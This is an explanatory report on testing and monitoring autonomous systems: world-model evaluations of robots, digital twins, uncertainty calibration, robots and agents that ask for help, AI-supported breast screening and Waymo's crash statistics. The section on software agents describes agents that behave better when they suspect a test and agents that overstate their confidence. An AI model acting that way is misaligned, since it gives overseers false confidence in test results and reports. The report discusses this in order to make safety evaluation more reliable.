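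*GigaWorld-1* (2026) explains how such a test works. The world model starts with a real camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". The robot's control program chooses an action, the world model generates the image that should follow, and the control program uses that image to choose its next action. A person or another AI model then watches the generated video and judges whether the robot succeeded. Researchers compare each control program's success rate in the videos with its rate on a real robot.

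Predicted and real success rates can be closely correlated. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a comparison of six control programs over 90 real sessions each. The world model generated videos from each session's first image and the robot's actions, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for a different world model, which also produced roughly the right mix of failure types.

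But predictions that correlate highly with real results can still be far too optimistic. If three control programs succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and the world model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier than they were for the real robot. One cause of such errors, according to *DreamTrue* (2026), is that existing models sometimes showed a robot finishing its task after it had failed to grasp the object. The paper's improved model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the researchers measured this against an ordinary simulator instead of real robots.

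*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are useful for ranking control programs. A developer can use such a ranking to choose which of two programs to improve, but it is not enough for a safety case, which must establish how often the chosen program will fail.

A simulator can predict the overall success rate accurately and still be wrong about individual trials. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compares videos generated by a world model with 105 real robot trials. The percentages it reports imply that the robots succeeded in nine trials and failed in 96. The world model predicted ten successes, close to the real total, but only three of them were in trials where the robots had succeeded. An older model used for comparison reproduced none of the real successes.

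In that comparison, as in the one with the 0.983 correlation, the researchers replayed recorded actions, so the control program never had to respond to a generated image. In a full test it would, and one wrong image early on could change every later action. These experiments also involve tasks that robots often fail. A control program that completed all 90 sessions could still have a failure rate as high as about 3% by the 3/n bound, so trials on this scale can't check a world model's predictions about rare accidents.

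### A digital twin that monitors a working vehicle

The tests described so far take place before a machine starts work, but a digital twin can keep comparing predictions with measurements afterwards. *Uncertainty Quantification and Runtime Monitoring Using Environment-Aware Digital Twins* (Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a driverless farm vehicle that has to follow a straight line.

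Their model needs only a few quantities. Let y be the vehicle's distance to the left of the line, θ the angle between its heading and the line, v its speed, L the distance between its axles and δ its steering angle. Then

rate of change of y = v sin θ

rate of change of θ = (v/L) tan δ

Every tenth of a second, the controller reads y and θ and sets the steering to

δ = −(aθ + by)

where a and b determine how strongly it corrects each error, up to the largest angle the wheels can turn. With a and b both set to 1, a vehicle that is 5 centimetres to the left of the line and pointing 0.02 radians further left will steer 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees, to the right.

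Real sensors and motors are less precise than this, so Woodcock and colleagues add random errors to the position and heading readings and to the speed and steering. They want the vehicle to stay within 10 centimetres of the line, but the typical error in the position reading is also 10 centimetres, so a single reading beyond the limit is poor evidence that anything is wrong. To establish what is normal, they simulate the journey 10,000 times with these errors and record how far the vehicle strays beyond the limit and for how long.

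While the vehicle is working, the monitor then repeats six steps.

1. It averages the recent readings from each sensor and motor.
2. It calculates how much those readings vary.
3. It compares this variation with the random errors assumed in the simulations.
4. If they differ too much, it alerts the user that the simulations rest on wrong assumptions and need repeating.
5. It measures how far the vehicle has gone over the limit, and for how long.
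6. If this does not fit the simulated pattern, it alerts the user that the vehicle is unsafe.

Engineers could also have an alert trigger a fail-safe mode, such as stopping the vehicle. Woodcock and colleagues list this as one possible response, along with maintenance, recalibrating the twin and searching for the cause. The alert in step 4 is especially useful because it can show that the twin itself has become unreliable before anyone acts on its predictions.

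The monitor needs enough readings to distinguish a real change from chance. If the typical position error rises from 10 to 12 centimetres, an estimate based on ten readings could easily be off by 2 centimetres by chance, so the monitor would need about 100 for reasonable confidence. At ten readings a second, that takes ten seconds. In that time, the farm vehicle, which moves at 1 metre a second, would travel 10 metres, but a taxi moving at 10 metres a second would travel 100. A twin of this kind is therefore better at detecting gradual wear than at preventing a collision a few seconds away.

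Engineers can use the same simulations to decide what to repair or replace. In the farm example, a better satellite positioning receiver reduced straying more than a better steering motor did.

The example used only simulated data, so it demonstrates the method but does not show how many real faults the monitor would catch. The monitor also checks only the quantities in its model. If someone were lying in the vehicle's path, the vehicle's position, heading, speed and steering would all look normal until it hit them. Detecting the person would require a separate system with its own cameras and failure modes.

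### When the twin is wrong

A mismatch between the twin and the machine shows that something has changed, but often not what. For example, as the farm vehicle wears, friction in its wheels changes and its speed controllers perform worse. Engineers could lubricate the joints, adjust the controllers or change the twin to match the worn vehicle. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* that the same mismatch may come from an incorrect value in the model, from physics that the model leaves out or from a learned model that has seen too little data. Measurements from normal work may not be enough to distinguish these causes.

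Updating the twin can therefore hide a fault. Suppose a taxi's brakes wear until it slows by 4 metres per second every second instead of 5. From 10 metres a second, it now needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 10. If the twin adjusts its brake setting slightly every day, its predictions will remain accurate and it may never report a mismatch. Engineers also need to set a fixed minimum for braking performance so that worn brakes get repaired.

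The twin's own estimates of uncertainty may not reveal the problem either. Chen and colleagues warn that the ranges produced by many common methods depend on choices such as the design of the neural network, and may contain the true value less often than they should. Engineers can correct the ranges by calibrating them on fresh data, but the limits of calibration already described still apply. Some methods also measure only uncertainty due to lack of knowledge and leave out noise, so a twin could give a narrow range for a stopping distance that varies widely from one patch of road to the next.

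Monitors that track prediction errors are simple and need little computing power, but they raise an alarm only after predictions have worsened. Other monitors compare incoming data with older data and may react sooner, though they can need more data and computing power. They can also react to harmless changes. When a taxi starts working at night, its camera images look very different, but a digital twin that predicts its braking may be as accurate as before. A person or another check must still decide whether a detected change matters.

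Another weakness of checking the twin during operation is that engineers see only the conditions the machine happens to meet, whereas before release they can choose tests across the whole operating domain. They may see six months of accurate predictions for a taxi in a dry city and learn almost nothing about the twin's accuracy on ice. The correct answers needed to check the predictions may also arrive late, or a person may have to supply them, which brings back some of the human work the twin was supposed to save.

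An untested update can make a model worse. Chen and colleagues found that most existing approaches either stop the machine while engineers validate the new model or start using the new model on the assumption that it is better. In their alternative, the current model stays in control while a copy learns from new data. The copy takes over only after it passes tests on data that arrived after the update. This protects the machine from a bad update, but a model that passes today may still be wrong when conditions change again. Checking each component separately isn't enough either, because a small error in estimating the machine's position can grow as it passes through the models that use the estimate.

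There is still little evidence about digital twins that intervene by themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated feedback from the virtual system to the physical one. Most of the research therefore concerns twins that inform people, and the safety benefit of these twins depends on whether somebody responds to their alerts correctly and in time.

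### Software agents that misjudge whether a test is real

The driving software in the track experiment had no concept of a test, so it treated the dummy as it would have treated a pedestrian. An AI agent that works through a computer, however, can reason about whether its situation is real. If it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its test results will create false confidence, even if the test environment copies every technical detail of the real one.

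Suppose that in 95% of its tests an agent suspects it is being tested, and that it always behaves well when it suspects this. Only the other 5% can show how it acts when it has no such suspicion. A thousand tests with no misconduct would then include just 50 informative ones, and the 3/n bound on the rate of misconduct would rise from 0.3% to 6%.

Apparent improvements would also be hard to interpret. If a new version of the agent misbehaved less often in tests but more often suspected it was being tested, engineers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would remain when the agent was sure its work was real.

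The opposite mistake can do direct harm. Suppose testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to real systems. If the agent believes them, it may damage those systems during what it thinks is a harmless exercise.

In a case like this, the first error is human, since the agent is working from a false description of its environment. It would be safer not to rely on that description. Engineers can independently check that a test environment is isolated before they start, and can train agents to stop when they find signs that a supposed simulation is real. Stopping is a form of deferral, and it works only if the agent gives those signs enough weight.

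## Experiments and trials of systems that act on their own uncertainty

A system that stops or asks for help when it is unsure protects people only if it becomes unsure before it fails. Researchers have tested whether this happens in image recognition, driving, robotics, software and medicine.

### Overconfidence and how it grows

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, a gap of 5. Its expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 12.5 points.

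*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but worse calibrated. On a standard set of images, an older five-layer network was about as accurate as it was confident. A 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. During training, a network improves its score by giving a higher probability to the correct answer. Once a large network gets nearly all its training images right, it can improve further only by becoming more confident. It is then just as confident about new images, where it makes more mistakes.

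Guo and colleagues recommended a correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. If two answers have raw scores of 4 and 0, the higher one gets a probability of 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 reduces it to 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that much of the error is usually general overconfidence or underconfidence, which one number can largely correct. But engineers choose the number using a sample of images and have to assume that later images will come from the same source.

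In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. They also tried two methods that combine several predictions. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and the ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for two sets of images. A quarter of the distortions produced errors at least as large as those in the "worst quarter" columns.

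| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with every method as distortion increased, though ensembles held up best. On ad-click data, the model was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than with no correction. Entirely new kinds of input were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in samples from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

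Ensembles can also fail in current driving software. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested an ensemble of object detectors in simulated bad weather. In one case, the ensemble gave a stop sign a probability near zero for much of the approach, and a high probability only when the car was 11 to 12 metres away. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 10 metres a second needs 15 metres to stop. The near-zero average also means that all the detectors had missed the sign, so the car could not have used disagreement between them as a warning.

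### Predicting a driving failure

A driving system can measure its uncertainty by comparing several possible plans. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a design for sharing control between a person and a car, does this by checking how much the planned paths differ at one moment and from one moment to the next. It requests human help when the resulting score passes a threshold. For this to work on the road, the score has to rise early enough for someone to act, but not so often that people ignore the requests.

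Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether uncertainty estimates could predict failures in a simulated car that steered itself around a track. They trained its networks in sunny weather and set the alarm threshold from sunny laps. The car then left the track 265 times, either in bad weather and darkness or because the researchers had given it a faulty network. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that raises an alarm when a camera image looks unlike its training images.

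| Cause of the failures | Ensemble, 1 s ahead | Ensemble, 3 s ahead | SelfOracle, 1 s ahead | SelfOracle, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moderate rain, fog or snow | 100% | 70% | 98% | 62% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 81% | 82% | 41% |

The three-second figures matter more because the car, at 30 miles an hour, travels only 13 metres in one second but needs about 25 metres to stop, assuming the half-second delay and braking used earlier. At three seconds, the ensemble predicted fewer failures in moderate weather than in extreme weather, probably because light fog changes the images less. Drivers are likely to meet moderate weather much more often than extreme weather.

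False alarms depended on the size of the ensemble. With 50 networks, every warning in extreme conditions was correct, but 28% of the three-second warnings in moderate weather were false. Grewal and colleagues thought five or ten networks would be more practical, but with ensembles that small, more than half of the warnings in extreme conditions were false. They also reported each method's results at the alarm threshold that worked best on these failures, and engineers could not know that threshold in advance.

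The previous test had no other traffic, and the results are weaker on busy roads. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in simulated highway and junction traffic. The monitor reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software rather than estimating uncertainty. It has learned from simulated crashes which patterns in those outputs come before a collision.

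The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of safe video frames would trigger a warning, and counted a collision as detected only after three warnings in a row. The monitor detected 33% of the highway collisions and 83% of those at the junction, on average about two seconds in advance. SelfOracle detected 29% and 68%. At ten frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate would produce one false warning every ten seconds on average, although requiring three in a row would remove many of them. The test collisions came from the same two types of scenario as the training collisions, so the experiment doesn't test how well the monitor would detect collisions in a new type of scenario.

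A scene's unfamiliarity can also be almost unrelated to its danger. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined 5,119 moments from recorded city drives. They counted a planned path as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided. Risk scores based on the software's measure of how unusual the scene was ranked a random failure above a random success 50% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

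Monitors that Advani and colleagues trained on examples of failure did much better. One that used only the car's motion, its route instruction and its planned path achieved 90%. If the car had rejected the riskiest fifth of its plans, the failure rate among the rest would have fallen from 31% to 17%. But many of these failures were harmless differences from the human's driving. The same kind of monitor achieved only 70% for plans that came within a metre of another road user.

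These results are consistent if unfamiliarity predicts failure mainly where it causes failure. SelfOracle did well in snow and darkness, which were new to the car, and worst when a faulty network failed on a sunny track. Most of the city scenes were ordinary, so bad plans usually had a cause other than an unfamiliar image.

### From a warning to a response

*Dual Stress* (2026) tested whether a car could use an early warning to avoid a crash. It reran 85 simulated collisions in which an alarm had sounded, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. The alarm measured stress in the car's motion planner rather than uncertainty. The researchers had not yet tried braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the alarm's timing and how much from braking itself.

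*AutoAgent0* (2026) relies less on the driving model's assessment of its own performance. A separate detector looks for people and obstacles, and fixed rules check whether each planned path would hit them or leave the road. If every plan fails the check, a language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward or reversing, and the rules check that too. In a simulated test with unfamiliar situations, this system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases the car found no acceptable manoeuvre and stopped.

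A separate detector can catch a person that the driving model misses with high confidence. However, the researchers gave the detector extra training on pedestrians and obstacles for this test, so part of the improvement came from better detection of known hazards.

### Robots that ask for help

Robots that work indoors can usually wait for an answer, so asking for help is much easier for them than for vehicles on the road. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Instructions to such a robot can be ambiguous, as when someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

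1. The language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects, and proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a probability to each letter. Comparing letters avoids a problem with comparing whole sentences, which become less probable as they get longer.
3. The robot keeps every option above a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction from 400 examples with known answers.
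4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on whole tasks so that the guarantee covers the complete plan. They score each task by the lowest confidence the model gave the correct action at any step.

The KnowNo experiments used a robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans, and a robot arm that sorted toy food in several steps, with a target of 75%. The experiments compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, tuned to produce equally good plans, that adds up the model's uncorrected probabilities.

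| Task and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets but often asked for help. In 100 kitchen trials, it made 67 requests, which produced about 25 more correct plans. The other 42 or so did not change whether the plan was correct. With GPT-3.5 as its language model, which was worse at these multiple-choice questions, KnowNo still produced 87% correct plans, as conformal prediction should, but it asked for help in 86% of trials.

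The guarantee covers the plan, so it doesn't prevent the robot from dropping the bowl. It also holds only if the list of objects is accurate, new tasks resemble the 400 examples and the person always answers correctly. Many of the tasks were ambiguous by design, which favours asking because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant. But a person who is asked about a strange object at a dark junction may not know the answer.

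Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models don't produce a list of options to show a person, so *INSIGHT* (2025) looks for uncertainty in the movements themselves. The model builds each movement from a series of small numerical choices, and a second, smaller network learns to use the probabilities of those choices to predict when the robot needs help. A request for help counts as correct if the robot has stopped making progress or is going to fail.

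A fair test of a system that asks for help has to penalise needless requests, because a robot that always asks would catch every failure. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a monitor for robot failures, therefore averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts without a false alarm, so a robot that always asks would score 50%. The paper's main measure also gives credit for early warnings.

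The confidence of these models also needs correction. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), the first study of the problem, found them miscalibrated. It proposed combining the model's confidence over several prompts and correcting it separately for each part of a movement. *VLAConf* (2026) instead measures how closely the robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations, then uses the outcomes of real attempts to convert that resemblance into a probability of success. Both corrections must be fitted to examples, so they have the same weakness as temperature scaling when the robot moves to a very different kitchen.

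### Whether software agents know when they will fail

Software agents can report their confidence in words, but their reports are often far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. If such an agent had to hand a task to a human whenever it estimated its chance of success at less than 50%, it would still keep most of the tasks it was going to fail.

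The agent's estimates of whether it would succeed, made before starting a task, tended to distinguish successes from failures better than its reviews of the finished work, even though it had less information at the start. The difference wasn't always statistically significant. Perhaps an agent that has misunderstood a task repeats the misunderstanding when it checks the result. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

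*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 percentage points. OpenAI has since released newer models. Asking agents to do more work on their uncertainty also slightly reduced their average success rate across five models, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate one.

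The paper also shows that an uncertainty estimate can predict failure without measuring the agent's uncertainty. Researchers often multiply an agent's confidence in each step to get its confidence in the whole task. With 95% confidence in every step, a ten-step attempt scores 60% and a 40-step attempt 13%. Longer attempts fail more often on some tasks, so the product predicts failure there even if the confidence figures are meaningless. When random numbers replaced the agents' figures, the product still identified failures on some sets of tasks. The length of an attempt can be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the agent recognises its own mistakes.

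Engineers can correct an agent's confidence estimates if it is overconfident by a consistent amount and they have enough checked results from the same kind of work.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest test of using a machine to direct human attention comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers.

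*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. For 1,000 women, that is about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so roughly 120 mammograms got a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for missed cancers.

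| Outcome | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers missed and diagnosed before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer missed cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and it did. It didn't show that fewer cancers were missed.

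The share of cancers found at screening rose significantly, which can happen because radiologists miss fewer cancers or because they find extra ones that would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. The expert panel considers finding most of the extra cancers a real benefit because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference in cancers found among the first 80,033 women was not yet statistically significant.

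The MASAI trial supports directing people's attention to the cases where it is most useful, but its software sorted mammograms by the likelihood of cancer rather than by its own uncertainty. An obvious tumour should get a high risk score even though the software's uncertainty is low, while a blurred image might get a low score and still need a second look. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones. The radiologists also had the software's support while reading, so the extra cancers detected may be due to that support rather than to the choice of one reader or two.

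### False alarms and handovers in unfamiliar conditions

MASAI and KnowNo both tested new cases from the same setting as the earlier ones. In experiments that changed the conditions, riskier cases still tended to get higher uncertainty scores, but the rates of errors and requests for help that engineers had measured beforehand were much less reliable. A system that errs once in 1,000 decisions or asks for help once an hour in familiar conditions may do either far more often elsewhere.

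*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a driving monitor that compares its reading of a scene with a forecast of what other road users will do. The improved version raised two false alarms in nearly six minutes of familiar, uneventful driving, but 60 in eight minutes of highway footage from another source. The software had learned to find lanes from a yellow centre line, which the highways lacked, and it could fit a lane in only 4.5% of the frames.

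If each alarm sent a request to a remote assistant, a fleet of 3,000 cars would send about 1,000 requests a minute at the alarm rate for familiar roads and 22,500 at the rate for unfamiliar ones. The 70 assistants in the earlier example could answer 140 a minute. A monitor of this kind would need to raise far fewer false alarms, even on familiar roads, or trigger a response that doesn't involve a person.

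*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests such a response in a simulated electricity network. A learned controller hands over to a conventional optimisation program when an ensemble's uncertainty is too high. Under unfamiliar conditions, the conventional program took over 61.5% of the time, leaving the learned controller in charge for less than half. These handovers removed 88% of the learned controller's excess cost from breaking the network's limits. Handing over equally often at random might have removed roughly 60%, so the uncertainty estimate helped to time the handovers.

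*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, asks researchers to report what triggers a safety system, how often it intervenes and how much it slows the car down. Without this information, a car that avoids collisions by stopping constantly can look as good as one that recognises danger. The electricity network also had a reliable substitute ready to take over. A car at a dark junction can switch to simpler driving rules, but if those don't cover the situation, it has to stop or get help from a person.

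## Safety records of systems operating without a human on board

Driverless taxis on public roads already combine simulated testing, self-monitoring and remote help. Their crash records show how safe the combination is, though not how much each part contributes. Waymo's record is the most useful because other American companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

### Waymo's crashes and the number expected of human drivers

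Waymo's latest results, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June. The table compares Waymo's crashes with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
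|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, from about 93 expected to 7.

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate a precise rate. Assuming the number of crashes in a given distance varies only by chance, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of between 85% and 99% from the human benchmark. Even with 8.8 crashes, the difference would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high.

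Evidence from single cities is much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

A growing fleet can also look more dangerous than it is if crashes are counted in total rather than per mile. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as it added cars, while its crashes per mile fell.

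The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The method comes from papers that Waymo's researchers published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

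1. They take Waymo's crashes from the reports that the company must file with NHTSA. For serious injuries, they also check the police report.
2. They take human crashes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, and divide them by the miles people drive there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways.
3. They count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, since a collision between two human drivers involves both of them. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting it once would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.
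4. They raise the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of them to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
5. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Steps 4 and 5 have large effects. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

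To see what the location weighting does, suppose people do 80% of their driving in suburbs, where they have one crash per million miles, and 20% downtown, where they have six. Their average is two crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.5, the rate people would have if they drove the same mix. If the fleet has 1.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 25% lower than the city average but 67% lower than that of people driving in the same places.

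Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, compared with human benchmarks of 6.71 and 2.49. The reported reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The reductions differ mostly because the human benchmark varies far more between the two cities than Waymo's crash rate does.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but the weighting can't adjust for time of day because Waymo lacks data on how far people drive at each hour. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data covers driving in snow, because Waymo's cities get hardly any.

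### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers removed duplicates and events such as running over debris or scraping the underside of the car, which left 736 crashes. They read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

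Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The size of the reduction depends heavily on the judgement about reporting. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe", and if the researchers had counted only the definite ones, the reduction would have been about 88%.

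The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is partly coincidental, because the IIHS estimated a lower human rate than Waymo's benchmark (1.49 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77) but also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo. The two analyses also cover different periods.

The study found a much smaller reduction for all crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo had 35% fewer than human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that this may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes the police hear about. Location probably affected the result too, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area and didn't give extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis work.

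Some of the other differences tilt the comparison in Waymo's favour. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, where crashes are usually less severe. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage for each speed limit.

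The study also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. These results help to explain the rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes well can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over whether it is hit from behind.

### Objections to the record

#### Changing software

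When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average American driver. Even that estimate assumed that software updates never introduced a new defect, which he considered unrealistic.

The first part of the objection no longer applies, because the fleet has grown. By the time of its 170-million-mile results, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would take about 16 months. The second part still applies, because Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since the service began.

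Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Smaller groups would give less certain results, and each new release has to pass its own safety review. This is a good reason to combine versions for serious crashes but a weaker one for injuries. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week covers 24 million miles in six weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 16, so a release no safer than human drivers would be easy to detect. Waymo could therefore publish injury rates for each major release, or at least each quarter.

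The combined results give some indirect evidence that updates have not made the cars worse. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers after 170 million miles, and 95% fewer after 271 million. Both figures imply a total of about three serious crashes, so the cars seem to have had few or none in the latest 100 million miles, when human drivers would be expected to have roughly 20. The count may still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived.

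Calculations that assume the software doesn't change can still be useful. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted Koopman's point but argued that a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

#### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes in its record were fatal. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about six per 271 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having three or fewer fatal crashes.

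Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about speeding and inattention, which a computer can avoid. But reconstructions of crashes caused by people can't include new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

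#### Blame

In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman points out that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are very different claims. Waymo's main figures include every crash in which another vehicle, person or object touches the car, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. A record limited to those 10 would look much better, but it could leave out crashes in which the car behaved legally and still surprised the driver behind.

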